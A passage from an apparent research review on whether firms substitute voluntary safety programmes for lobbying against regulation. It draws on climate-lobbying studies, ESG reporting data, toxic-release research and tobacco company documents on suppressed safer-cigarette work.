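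The two teams disagree only about the general public, the one group Kim and colleagues tested. Their results don't contradict the findings on activists and officials, who matter more for most bills. Few voters hear of a given safety bill, but its sponsor, a committee chair and the governor can each decide whether it becomes law. However, officials answering a survey don't have to face donors, party leaders or angry constituents. The experiments show that voluntary programmes can change what officials say they want, but nobody knows how much of that change would last until a vote.

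### When a small step is a form of resistance

Malhotra and colleagues describe modest self-regulation as a political strategy and an understudied source of corporate power. If a small voluntary step is enough to lower demand for a law, a firm may take it for the same reason it hires a lobbyist. A step taken for that reason fits the definitions of both political resistance and voluntary safety effort.

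In the earlier worked example, a law that would cost the firm 100 has a 50% chance of passing. A serious voluntary programme costs 40 and pays for itself only if it cuts that chance to below about 17%. A token programme that costs 2, and also counts towards compliance, pays for itself if it cuts the chance to just under 49%. The small and disputed effects on opinion in the survey experiments might well justify the token programme but could hardly justify the serious one.

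Whether the public loses depends on which measures the firm pays for voluntarily. If every unit of spending bought the same amount of protection, any programme that saved the firm money would leave the public with less protection on average, because the firm could save only by spending less on protection. The public can gain if the firm starts with the measures that give the most protection for their cost, as it does in Fleckinger and Glachant's model.

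Survey experiments on countries' climate pledges suggest another way a modest promise can work against a stricter rule, because people use the pledge as a reference point for judging later policies. Low pledges made modest policies look legitimate and undercut more ambitious ones. Very high pledges also backfired, because people marked down ambitious policies that fell short of the target. These experiments concerned governments rather than companies, but an industry that gets to define a reasonable level of effort could benefit in the same way.

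This overlap makes it harder to test whether safety effort and lobbying are substitutes or complements. A researcher who counts a token programme as safety effort may find that effort and lobbying rise together, when the firm is only fighting the law in two ways. It helps to know how much harm the programme prevents compared with the proposed rule, and whether the firm continues it after the bill fails.

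### Firms that advertise safety and lobby against rules

According to the complements claim, a voluntary programme makes a firm's lobbying more persuasive. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this with Coca-Cola and bottle bills, which require shops or producers to refund a deposit on returned drink containers. Some participants read about the company's pledges to reduce plastic waste and others didn't. The researchers also told each participant either that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bill, that it opposed the bill, or nothing about its position. This gave six groups. The researchers didn't have to lie to any of them, because the company has backed such bills in some places and fought them in others.

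The pledges improved participants' opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They also didn't make the company meaningfully better at persuading people to support or oppose the bill. This is good evidence against the idea that a programme gives a company influence over public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about private meetings with legislators, and Kim and colleagues note that their studies provide little evidence about firms that lobby regulators directly.

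Exposing a voluntary programme as hollow might have the opposite effect. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 on 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures in an industry, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third read the same text and then a magazine-style article that accused the firms of greenwashing, or exaggerating their environmental efforts. Other participants read equivalent texts about car importers and electric vehicles.

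The accusation lowered belief in the effectiveness of the voluntary measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text, but it did not significantly change support for top-down regulation. Support for mandatory reporting was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the firms' claims, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Support for regulating plastic waste was already high, so there may have been little room for it to rise.

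Kolcava also found that left-leaning and environmentally concerned participants reduced their support for government intervention after reading about voluntary measures, and that the greenwashing accusation didn't raise their support above the level in the neutral group. Right-leaning participants moved the other way. These differences are only suggestive, because researchers can't randomly assign political leaning or environmental concern. But if they hold, they could matter more than the average effect, because voluntary measures would weaken support among the people most likely to campaign for a law.

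Customers may punish a firm even when voters don't. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales*, which combines two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, finds that people buy less from firms they see as socially hypocritical because they trust those firms less. This effect is smaller in industries with a poor ethical reputation, such as tobacco and gambling.

A firm can avoid much of this risk if it leaves the lobbying to a trade association. *Collective Irresponsibility* reports a survey experiment on airlines in four EU countries. Participants said they would be more willing to buy from an airline that lobbied for climate policies and less willing to buy from one that lobbied against them. The effects were much smaller when an airline association did the lobbying against climate policy. Participants then had no better airline to switch to, and they didn't switch to trains.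 People don't always buy what they say they would, but the result still gives firms that sell to consumers a motive to advertise their own safety work while their association fights the law. A firm's own public statements may therefore reveal little about its resistance.

### What threat does to organisations

The outcome of a regulatory threat depends on what happens inside the firm as well as on public opinion. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats in similar ways. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control moves up the hierarchy into fewer hands. Together, these changes push the organisation towards the response it has practised most.

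The theory predicts that senior managers at a firm facing costly legislation will decide more on their own and hear less from people further down, including safety advocates. It doesn't predict whether the firm will lobby. Under the same threat, a company with a large government-affairs department and a record of defeating bills would probably lobby, but one with long-established safety routines might fall back on those instead.

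Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, much of it on stress in individuals and conformity in small groups, and collected no new data. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the work that followed. They still called for research to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions, and for better methods of tracking the effects over time.

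A proposed law may not count as a threat under the theory. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting its workforce, define a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. A bill that could stop a company from selling its main product fits that definition, but one that would require a few audits a year from a rich company hardly does. If the theory is right, firms should close ranks more often under severe bills than under mild ones. Downsizing is also an imperfect guide to how firms react to bills, because staff in a shrinking company are reacting to the loss of colleagues as well as to the outside threat.

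Research on firms has also found evidence that a threat can instead break old habits by giving managers a reason to change. Prospect theory, an influential account of risky choices, holds that people who expect a loss often take bigger risks to avoid it. George (2006) and co-authors combined it with threat-rigidity theory to predict how executives respond when their organisation's legitimacy is in danger. A company might well take bigger risks and become more rigid at the same time, for instance by betting heavily on an untried political campaign while letting fewer people question the bet.

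*Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review about emergency management, finds that rigid, habitual responses sometimes work but often do harm when a threat is large and new. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that organisations can reduce such rigidity with methods such as crew resource management, a form of aviation training that teaches junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. If that is right, a firm's habits before the bill appears would partly determine whether its safety advocates keep their influence.

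### Dissent in threatened groups

In experiments, outside threats fairly consistently make people cooperate more with their own group. In one, 105 young adults in groups of three decided how much to contribute to a common good while under threat of electric shocks. They free-rode less than people under no threat and kept cooperating for longer. Weisel and Zultan found that cooperation depended on participants seeing the threat as aimed at the whole group; an equally large threat seen as aimed at each member separately didn't have the same effect. By this logic, a bill that fines the company should unite its staff more than one that makes particular executives personally liable.

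A group that works harder together could still listen to its critics. One experiment came closer to testing whether an outside threat makes people less tolerant of dissent. It presented Americans with a threat from a highly cohesive group of Chinese men, and they became more averse to opposing political beliefs and keener to share their own beliefs with other Americans. A companion experiment with Republicans and Democrats also measured attitudes towards members who challenged their own side's beliefs, but some of its results contradicted the researchers' predictions.

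Other experiments suggest that people respond better to criticism from insiders than from outsiders. In a series of ten, participants put off their own tasks to argue against criticism from outsiders, and paid more to punish outside critics than insiders who had made the same criticism. Two larger follow-up studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect but cast doubt on the usual explanations for it. This suggests that colleagues would be more receptive to an engineer who says that a product is unsafe than to a campaigner who says the same thing.

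The advantage may disappear during a fight over a bill. An employee who argues for the bill's safeguards is repeating what the company's opponents say, so colleagues may start to treat that employee as an opponent. An experiment that compares insiders with outsiders can't show how people treat an insider who sides with outsiders. In some of the experiments, giving people another way to affirm their group made them less eager to argue with outside critics and improved their work. Managers might get some of the same benefit by praising the company's safety record before a difficult discussion.

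Small groups of volunteers also lack most of what discourages dissent in a company. Volunteers can snub a critic or pay a small sum to punish one, but managers can move the critic to another team, withhold a promotion or make severance pay conditional on silence. Company lawyers may advise staff not to put safety concerns in writing because a court could later order the firm to hand over the documents. That advice would keep information from senior managers even if nobody resented the person who raised the concern. But a valued engineer can threaten to join a competitor, which gives some dissenters more protection than any laboratory volunteer has.

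## Firm-level data on lobbying and voluntary programs

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to disclose what they spend and which issues they lobby on. It also requires many factories to disclose toxic chemical releases, and large companies increasingly publish reports on their environmental and social record. Researchers can match these records to check whether the firms that lobby also make voluntary efforts. Baron's model predicts that a firm that does more of one will do less of the other.

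Most of these studies compare different companies, or the same company in different years, and don't measure how likely the companies thought a law was. A few track what happened as the threat of a law grew, but each measures either pollution or lobbying, not both.

### Clean and dirty firms in the climate fight

From 2006 to 2009, Congress debated several bills to limit greenhouse gases. The Waxman–Markey bill, which came closest to passing, would have capped emissions and made companies hold tradable permits for what they emitted. The House passed it in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

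In *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016) matched lobbying disclosures with emissions estimates for 1,141 firms to see which ones lobbied on these bills. Their sample had 3,194 firm-years, counting each firm once for every year of data. Firms lobbied on climate in 460 of those firm-years. The number of firms lobbying rose from 54 in 2006 to 160 in 2009, when a law looked most likely.

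Delmas and colleagues first estimated what made a firm lobby on climate, and then what determined how much it spent, correcting for the fact that firms choose whether to lobby. They controlled for sector, year, total assets, debt, profitability, investment, market concentration, shareholder pressure and climate policy in the firm's home state. They compared each firm's lobbying with its emissions from the year before, so that the lobbying couldn't have affected the emissions figure.

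Firms with higher emissions were more likely to lobby. Among the firms that lobbied, however, spending followed a U-shape, with its lowest point at about 0.8 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The published coefficients imply that a firm emitting ten times that amount, or a tenth of it, would spend about $1.6 million a year more than a firm at the low point, a large difference given that the average lobbying firm spent $2.3 million. The U-shape also appeared when the researchers looked only at the most polluting sectors, and when they compared each of 210 firms with itself over time.

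There is less evidence for the clean side of the U than the headline result suggests. In 11 of the 18 sectors, every firm that lobbied emitted more than 0.8 million tons. Those sectors supply 348 of the 460 firm-years of lobbying, so at least three-quarters of the firm-years are on the side where spending rises with pollution. The study's main example of a clean firm, the Californian utility PG&E, is also on that side. It emitted 4.26 million tons, which is little for a utility but more than five times the turning point.

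A firm's total lobbying spending can be a misleading measure of its resistance to regulation. In 2008, PG&E spent an estimated $27 million on climate lobbying, second only to ExxonMobil's $29 million, while Southern Company, one of the most polluting utilities, spent about $14 million. By that measure, PG&E was nearly twice as hostile to climate regulation as Southern. Yet PG&E openly supported a cap on emissions, and in 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed one.

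Lobbying totals, including those for AI companies, don't show which side a company is on, because disclosure forms don't require it to say. Delmas and colleagues therefore had to infer each firm's position from its emissions. They note that CDP, which collects emissions data from large companies, has begun asking those companies what positions they lobby for. Combining the answers with the spending records would clearly improve the data, although the answers are self-reported.

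The spending figures are also rough. The researchers counted all the money in a lobbying report as climate lobbying even if the report also covered other subjects, which exaggerates the spending of companies that lobby on many issues. They had to leave out money spent through trade associations, which don't disclose what each member contributes. The Chamber spent more than $60 million against climate legislation in 2008, over twice as much as any single company spent on climate lobbying. A company that reported little climate lobbying of its own could have paid for part of that campaign.

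A company may have low emissions because of what it makes or when it built its plants, rather than because of voluntary effort. The U-shape therefore shows which firms care most about the outcome of a bill, but not whether effort replaces lobbying. It also suggests that some firms with good records and heavy lobbying want the law to pass. Those firms wouldn't be evidence for the complements claim, which concerns lobbying against a rule.

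### Lobbying and voluntary frameworks in Brussels and Washington

In a 2022 paper, Bernhagen, Kollman and Patsiurko tested more directly whether companies that lobby also join voluntary schemes, using data on 2,071 large companies from 43 countries. The two schemes they studied were the Global Reporting Initiative, which gives companies a standard format for reporting their environmental and social impact, and the United Nations Global Compact, which asks them to commit to principles on matters such as human rights and the environment.

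Many of the same features predicted both lobbying and joining. Companies with higher revenues were more likely to lobby in Washington, to lobby in Brussels and to join either scheme. Because large firms do more of both, a simple count will show that firms that lobby are also more likely to join, even if neither activity affects the other.

Bernhagen and colleagues still found the link in the EU after controlling for revenue, ownership, industry and several features of the company's home country. A company with a public-affairs office in Brussels was about 26 percentage points more likely to join the Global Compact than a similar company without one (95% confidence interval 18 to 33 points). This is a big effect because only 24% of the whole sample had joined.

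Bernhagen and colleagues found the opposite sign in the United States. Among the 439 companies that lobbied in Washington, those that spent more were less likely to use the Global Reporting Initiative. The researchers put the effect of doubling a lobbying budget at about 8%. The estimate is negative, but their calculation leaves some doubt about its size. They multiply a coefficient of −0.253 by the natural logarithm of 2, which would give a fall of about 17.5 percentage points. The 8% figure would be correct only if they had measured spending in base-10 logarithms.

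They conclude that responsibility schemes complement lobbying in the EU and substitute for it in the US. They suggest this is because the European Commission has promoted such schemes since the late 1990s, which gives companies that want access to European officials a reason to join. Swapping the two schemes made little difference, which supports the view that the place matters more than the particular scheme.

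But the European analysis compares companies that lobby with companies that don't, while the American analysis compares heavy spenders on lobbying with light spenders and leaves out companies that spend nothing. Both patterns could therefore hold in both places. Companies that lobby might join more schemes than companies that don't, while the heaviest spenders among them join fewer because they already have all the access they need. Bernhagen and colleagues used different measures because Brussels had no comparable spending data, and they advise caution for this reason.

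The American estimate has a further weakness. Joining a scheme might affect how much a company lobbies, so the researchers used only the differences in lobbying spending that they could predict from other company features. The main predictors were whether the company had its headquarters in the US and whether it was in aerospace and defence. The method fails if either feature affects reporting other than through lobbying. Defence companies also lobby heavily for contracts, subsidies and export permits, where a reputation for responsibility may help less. The negative result may therefore reflect the behaviour of companies seeking government business more than that of companies fighting a rule.

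### What companies publish when they lobby

*Corporate Lobbying and ESG Reports* (Liu, Wei and Zhang, 2023) followed 760 US companies from 1999 to 2017. ESG reports cover a company's environmental, social and governance record, and were voluntary in the US throughout that period. Liu, Wei and Zhang expected companies to use the reports to look respectable to legislators and to show that they could supply useful information. The researchers drew on earlier work by Werner, who argued that companies with better social reputations get more access to Congress.

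In an average year, 42% of the companies that lobbied issued a report, compared with 33% of those that didn't. Lasting differences between companies could explain that gap, so Liu and colleagues also compared each company with itself in other years and accounted for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Companies were still more likely to issue a report when they lobbied. The link was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for market value, number of employees, whether the company had issued a report the year before, and how common reports were in its sector.

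Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each report consisted of numbers, because they reasoned that numbers are easier to check than general claims. When companies lobbied, the share rose by 0.04 percentage points from an average of 4.6%. In an average report of about 18,000 words, that is roughly seven more numbers on top of more than 800. Adding the controls halved the increase. They call the increase small but not trivial, but a company's reports typically vary by about 0.7 points around its own average, more than 15 times the 0.04-point increase.

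The design is better than a comparison of different firms in a single year, but it can test whether reporting changed with lobbying only in the few companies that started or stopped lobbying. Of the 760 companies, 539 never lobbied during the period, and many of the other 221 lobbied year after year. The sample also leaves out companies that never issued a report. When the researchers instead used companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, the link was no longer statistically significant with the controls included. The amount a company spent on lobbying didn't predict reporting either, although the number of lobbying firms it hired did.

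If companies published reports mainly to win over legislators, the link between lobbying and reporting should have been strongest among those that most wanted direct access. Liu and colleagues treated donations to candidates from a company's political action committee as a sign that it wanted such access. Among companies whose committees donated, 49% of those that lobbied issued a report, compared with 47% of those that didn't lobby. The gap was wider among companies that gave nothing, at 39% and 31%. Donations may serve the same purpose as a report, as the researchers suggest, or the reports may have little to do with access.

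Other explanations are plausible. A scandal could lead a company both to hire lobbyists and to publish a reassuring report. A company that collects data for its lobbyists can also easily reuse the data in a report. Most of the lobbying probably concerned taxes, government spending or other subjects unrelated to the reports, so it wasn't resistance to rules on the harms the reports described.

An even bigger limitation is that publishing a report or joining the Global Compact does not in itself reduce harm. These studies can support the claim that companies advertise responsibility while they lobby, but not the complements claim, which holds only if real effort increases.

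### Toxic releases under a growing threat

Toxic emissions are a better measure of effort than reports. Maxwell and colleagues used conservation-group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation in each state. They divided each state's releases of the seventeen toxic chemicals by the output of seven manufacturing industries responsible for most of them, so a state didn't look clean just because it had few factories.

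The average state had about 2.2 members of the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council per thousand residents. In the published estimates, one more member per thousand was associated with lower releases per dollar of output, by about 5% of the average. That difference was smaller than the general decline in a single year, which was about 9% of the average across all states after allowing for the other factors. A growing national threat could explain part of that decline, but so could cleaner technology.

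The estimates also depend on how Maxwell and colleagues predicted membership. They relied partly on the share of residents with a degree and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, both of which could affect pollution directly. A state with more graduates may attract companies with newer plants, and voters can elect officials who enforce existing rules more strictly, regardless of how many people join the Sierra Club.

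Changes over time give somewhat better support. States with more predicted members cut their releases per dollar more between 1987 and 1992, and each additional member per thousand was associated with an extra cut of about 11% of the average release rate. States that started out dirtier also cut more, which Maxwell and colleagues attribute to cheaper opportunities for improvement, but the comparison accounted for this difference.

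Maxwell and colleagues' theoretical model also predicts that firms may give up voluntary effort if consumers can organise so easily that a law looks inevitable. They found no sign of this in the data, even in California, where it was most likely because the state had far more conservation-group members per resident than a typical state. Release rates converged in every state except Montana, where they didn't fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that Montana's residents still had unusually little political influence, a legacy of the decades when the Anaconda Copper company dominated the state. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it rests on one state.

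When the government first published the toxic-release figures in June 1989, companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, according to research that Maxwell and colleagues cite. Another study they cite found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Investors apparently expected pollution to become expensive, and managers acted as though they agreed. But investors may have feared lawsuits, clean-up costs or lost customers as much as new laws.

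In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to voluntarily cut releases of the same seventeen chemicals. Its 33/50 program was named after its targets, cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 from 1988 levels. Participants received favourable publicity and limited technical help, and faced no penalty for missing the targets or refusing to join. Releases of the seventeen chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals in the government's inventory fell by 22%.

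Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the program may have signalled a greater threat of federal regulation for the chemicals it covered. Comparing these chemicals with others accounts for any general decline in toxic releases, but it would still exaggerate the program's effect if the agency had picked chemicals that were easier to replace or that companies already planned to phase out. Companies could also count cuts they had made before the program existed, because reductions were measured from 1988, and critics accused the agency of overstating its results. Even if the program caused the whole difference, publicity and technical help may have mattered more than any threat.

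Maxwell and colleagues cite research in which voluntary cuts were more common in industries not dominated by a few firms. This is the opposite of what one might expect from free-riding, since a few large companies should find it easier to coordinate than many small ones. They also cite a survey which found that some companies might respond better to a pollution program run by their trade association. Trade associations also lobby, so a single organisation could manage both an industry's voluntary effort and its campaign against a law.

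Toxic releases fell fastest in states where the threat of regulation appears to have been stronger, so it is hard to argue that threats generally reduce voluntary effort. But the companies that cut their emissions may have lobbied less because they had less to fear from regulation, or lobbied more to avoid further cuts.

### The return on fighting Waxman–Markey

Research on the Waxman–Markey bill has good data on lobbying but none on voluntary effort. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and then whether the company's lobbying changed the bill's chances of passing.

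Their method uses a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. Suppose the price implies that a bill's chance of passing has risen by 10 percentage points, and a company's shares fall 1% more than market movements would explain. This suggests investors expect the bill's passage to reduce the company's value by about 10%, compared with the bill failing. Using price movements from many days, researchers can estimate this cost for each company without relying on what it tells Congress.

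In an earlier working paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng estimated that the Waxman–Markey bill would have reduced the value of listed firms by $150 billion, with larger losses in carbon-intensive sectors. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

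Meng and Rode found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain. Using a game-theoretic model, they calculated that all the lobbying together lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, which Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports as a drop from 55% to 42%. They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies they valued the law at roughly $460 billion.

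By a rough calculation, this made lobbying attractive. Thirteen per cent of $150 billion is $19.5 billion, more than 25 times what companies on both sides spent. The figures come from two different papers and depend on a model, so the exact ratio means little. But even a fifth of that ratio would have been a very good return. To match that return, voluntary emission cuts would have had to lower the bill's chances by a similar amount for less than about $4 billion across all listed firms. In the terms of the earlier worked example, K was high and the campaign was cheap.

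The 13-point estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the researchers had lobbying records only for listed firms, which accounted for about 86% of spending on the bill, and couldn't be sure how much other events affected its fate. Senator Edward Kennedy's death in August 2009 ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, President Obama gave priority to health care, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was growing.

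The research also suggests that lawmakers could reduce resistance by giving some companies free emissions permits, which can be done without raising the total allowed under a cap. Meng's working paper found that sectors entitled to free permits did better under the bill than they otherwise would have. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in its summary of the later study that careful targeting of free permits could raise a bill's chance of passing. However, this would mean giving permits to the companies most likely to fight the bill, which could reward those that had done least to cut their emissions beforehand.

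### Why firms that do both may still replace one with the other

Even with perfect records of lobbying and safety effort, a researcher who only compared firms with one another could draw the wrong conclusion. In this hypothetical example, a small company and a large one both respond to a new bill by doubling their lobbying and cutting their safety effort by a quarter. The figures are in millions of dollars.

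| Company | Lobbying before the bill | Effort before the bill | Lobbying under threat | Effort under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Large | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Both companies replaced some safety effort with lobbying when the bill appeared. But comparing the two companies in either period would suggest that lobbying and effort are complements, because the company that lobbies more also makes more effort. Dividing every figure by company size to control for it wouldn't reveal the substitution either. The companies would then look identical in each period, and lobbying and effort would seem unrelated.

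Following each company over time solves that problem but creates a timing problem. Delmas and colleagues cite Rivera's argument that business resistance to a protective policy grows until the government adopts it, then declines as the policy takes effect. A lobbying campaign can start within weeks, while a safety programme may need years of planning and new equipment. If a company approved a programme early in the fight but spent most of the money after the vote, annual data would show lobbying falling as safety effort rose, even though the same threat had caused both the lobbying and the safety effort.

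A convincing study would follow companies above and below a bill's threshold, such as a minimum company size, from before the bill was proposed until after it passed or failed. It would record which position each company lobbied for, include trade-association dues, and measure harm or safety spending instead of reports. None of the studies described here does all of this.

### Which firms fit which claim

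Large companies that lobby tend to join voluntary schemes and publish more about their conduct. For visible commitments, the data therefore support the complements claim more than the substitution claim. The pattern is strongest for companies with offices in Brussels, where officials have encouraged such schemes, and much weaker for American companies. The only direct sign of substitution is among the companies that spend the most on lobbying in Washington, and that estimate depends heavily on defence companies. It remains unknown whether companies that lobby against a rule also do more to reduce the harm it addresses, because no study here measures both.

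Companies with a good record that expect to profit from a rule fit neither claim. Their lobbying and voluntary effort can rise together, but they are lobbying for the rule. A researcher who counts a company like PG&E as resisting regulation will overstate the evidence for the complements claim.

Lobbying most plausibly replaces voluntary effort at companies with a lot to lose from a costly law, such as the carbon-intensive firms that faced Waxman–Markey. These firms were more likely to lobby, and lobbying by expected losers was more effective than lobbying by expected winners. Evidence is missing on whether they also cut back on voluntary effort. The makers and users of toxic chemicals also had a lot to lose, and their emissions fell. But they faced a vaguer threat than the climate lobbyists, who had a specific bill to defeat, and public emissions data made each company's progress easy to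 see.

Most of this research covers firms listed on a stock exchange, so it is harder to tell how privately held companies fit the pattern. Bernhagen and colleagues included some private companies and found that they were less likely than listed ones to lobby in Washington and also less likely to use the Global Reporting Initiative. That could mean lobbying and reporting go together, or only that companies without public shareholders have fewer reasons to do either.

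## Tobacco company records

Data on lobbying and emissions show what companies did, but rarely why. There is much more evidence of American cigarette makers' motives, because lawsuits forced them to hand over internal memos, minutes and research files. Each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and smokers, states and the federal government all used this right. In 1998, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts. They released more documents as part of that settlement, and a public archive now holds 14 million, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation*. Judge Gladys Kessler drew on such records in her 2006 ruling in the federal government's racketeering case. That ruling contained over 4,000 findings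 of fact, according to her later opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016).

Tobacco company records, like other files released through lawsuits, overrepresent bad conduct. A company that listens to its safety staff and fixes a product is less likely to end up in court, so its memos usually stay private. Smokers' lawyers also asked for documents about the harm from smoking, and researchers tend to search the archive for misconduct.

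The records also omit some of the worst conduct, because people who expect a court to read their memos write less candidly. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005), a legal study of the search for a safer cigarette, describes a talk that Samuel Witt, a lawyer at R.J. Reynolds, gave to marketing staff in June 1980. Witt told them to assume anything they wrote would end up on the front page. He asked whether their files held any "smoking guns", then answered that of course they did not. Givelber reads this as a veiled instruction to purge the files.

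### Liggett's palladium cigarette

Liggett & Myers began looking for a safer cigarette in 1955. Its researchers, among them the assistant research director James Mold, eventually treated tobacco with nitrates and palladium to make it burn more completely. When they tested the smoke residue on mice, tumours grew significantly less than with residue from ordinary cigarettes. Liggett spent about $15 million on the cigarette, known as project XA, but dropped it in 1978 or 1979 (Givelber gives both years) without selling it.

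Mold said the company acted on its lawyers' advice. Selling the cigarette would have shown that Liggett took the cancer evidence seriously, and smokers could have asked why Liggett hadn't sold it sooner. He also described pressure from other tobacco companies. SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate influence, reports an apparent threat of retaliation from Philip Morris and quotes a Liggett executive who wrote that "any domestic activity will increase risk of cancer litigation on existing products."

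The executive's sentence is better evidence of motive, because Mold gave his account years later, as a witness in a smoker's lawsuit. But lawyers working for Reynolds, who had good reason to look for flaws in Mold's account, called it "very problematic" for the industry. They found one contradiction. Reynolds had abandoned its own palladium filter partly because it thought the filter would use up the world's palladium within a year, while Mold said supply would not have been a problem. The lawyers thought the car industry's use of palladium seemed to support Mold.

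### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

Philip Morris closed Victor DeNoble's nicotine laboratory in 1984. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. Cigarette makers denied this throughout the 1980s. Their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, noted in a memo that a company couldn't defend smoking in court as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Philip Morris's in-house lawyers later accused both scientists of breaking their confidentiality agreements and threatened action if they did it again.

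The timing is consistent with a fear of lawsuits, since Philip Morris was a defendant in *Cipollone*, a smoker's case that began in 1983. But none of this is a recorded reason for closing the laboratory, and the evidence of motive is weaker here than in the other two cases. The memo came from the trade association rather than from the managers who made the decision, and the letters show that the company wanted the scientists to keep quiet, but not why it had stopped their work.

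### Jeffrey Wigand at Brown & Williamson

Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US cigarette maker, hired the biochemist Jeffrey Wigand in 1989 as vice president for research and development. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, his original job was to work on a safer cigarette, but the company dropped the project and fired him in March 1993.

In his diary, Wigand blamed J. Kendrick Wells, Brown & Williamson's assistant general counsel, and Thomas Sandefur, its president. After scientists from the company's parent group met in Vancouver in September 1989, Wells edited and shortened the minutes, although he hadn't been there. According to an entry from late 1990, Sandefur told Wigand to give up on "this safer kick or else." Wigand thought Sandefur feared that a safer cigarette would increase the company's liability for ordinary ones. Wigand also complained in the diary that colleagues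 were hiding earlier nicotine studies from him. The parent group had funded such research in the 1960s and 1970s, and it stayed secret until someone leaked stolen company documents in 1994.

The company said that Wigand had invented the diary after losing his job. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lawyers Grill Whistle-Blower Over Diary* (1996) reports that the company's lawyers hadn't substantiated this, though they got him to admit that one date was wrong. The original had disappeared, and the photocopy that the lawyers obtained covers only his first three years, so it can't show why he was dismissed. Wigand called Wells "an idiot" and Sandefur "an intellectual pygmy", so he could have lost his job over a personality clash rather than a dispute about safety.

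A company memo that Givelber quotes supports part of Wigand's account without relying on the diary. In October 1989 Wells rejected a proposal to approach regulators about selling cigarettes with less tar and lower "biological activity", the industry's euphemism for causing cancer. He wrote that science had not established that smoking caused disease, so no cigarette could be safer than another. So a lawyer was helping to decide which products the company would develop. His stated reason is harder to interpret, because it was also the company's defence in court and he knew a court might read the memo.

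### Lawyers in the laboratory

Company lawyers had been steering research for more than twenty years by then. In March 1966, lawyers and scientists at American Tobacco met to discuss the company's research. The company would study the chemistry and physics of smoke but leave health effects to outsiders. Ernest Wynder, an independent scientist, had already produced tumours by painting smoke residue on mice, and the industry disputed what this proved. A company lawyer named Brown warned that if American Tobacco ran similar tests, a jury or Congress would take that as an admission that such tests were meaningful. She also feared that any research the company could afford would look inadequate given the scale of cancer. Brown asked the scientists to tell the lawyers when they planned such experiments, but said the decision was the company's.

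Philip Morris had similar worries. The senior researcher Helmut Wakeham wrote that the industry's scientists had not been able to contribute to the health question "because of the liability suit situation". He testified about this years later, and was also asked under oath about a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological research in-house. In its proposed findings for the racketeering case, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended which research projects to approve and that six companies had accepted their recommendations. These are a litigant's claims rather than a court's findings, but they are consistent with the companies' own memos.

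Lawyers also controlled what staff wrote and where they kept it. Marie Brenner's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996) describes how Brown & Williamson shipped sensitive papers abroad to keep them out of lawsuits. Wells suggested telling staff that the aim was to clear out "deadwood", and that nobody should make notes about it. Witt's 1980 advice to Reynolds's marketers listed things to avoid, such as acknowledging a health problem or selling a "safer" cigarette.

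Lawyers were not responsible for every laboratory closure. Reynolds ran animal experiments from 1965 until 1970, when it shut the laboratory and laid off the scientists. One scientist said the company didn't want to collect information that might hurt it. Officials said an industry research council could do the work more efficiently. A toxicologist whom Reynolds's lawyers hired in 1985 blamed the closure on poor management and overspending.

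Even where lawyers did intervene, managers may have wanted them to. Givelber points out that avoiding health research made legal sense only for a company that had already decided to dispute the health evidence. If the research had cleared cigarettes, defence lawyers would have wanted to show it to a jury. On this view, the lawyers supplied reasons for a choice managers had made for commercial reasons, so removing the lawyers would not have restored the scientists' influence.

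### Lawsuits or regulation

A company that makes a safer product can give plaintiffs evidence against it. If a guest falls on a dark staircase and the owner installs a light the next day, US courts generally won't let the guest use the new light to prove that the owner was careless, but the guest can use it to show that a light was feasible if the owner disputes that. Cigarette makers argued that nobody could make cigarettes any safer, so feasibility was always in dispute. A successful safer cigarette would have helped the court case of every smoker who had fallen ill from the old kind.

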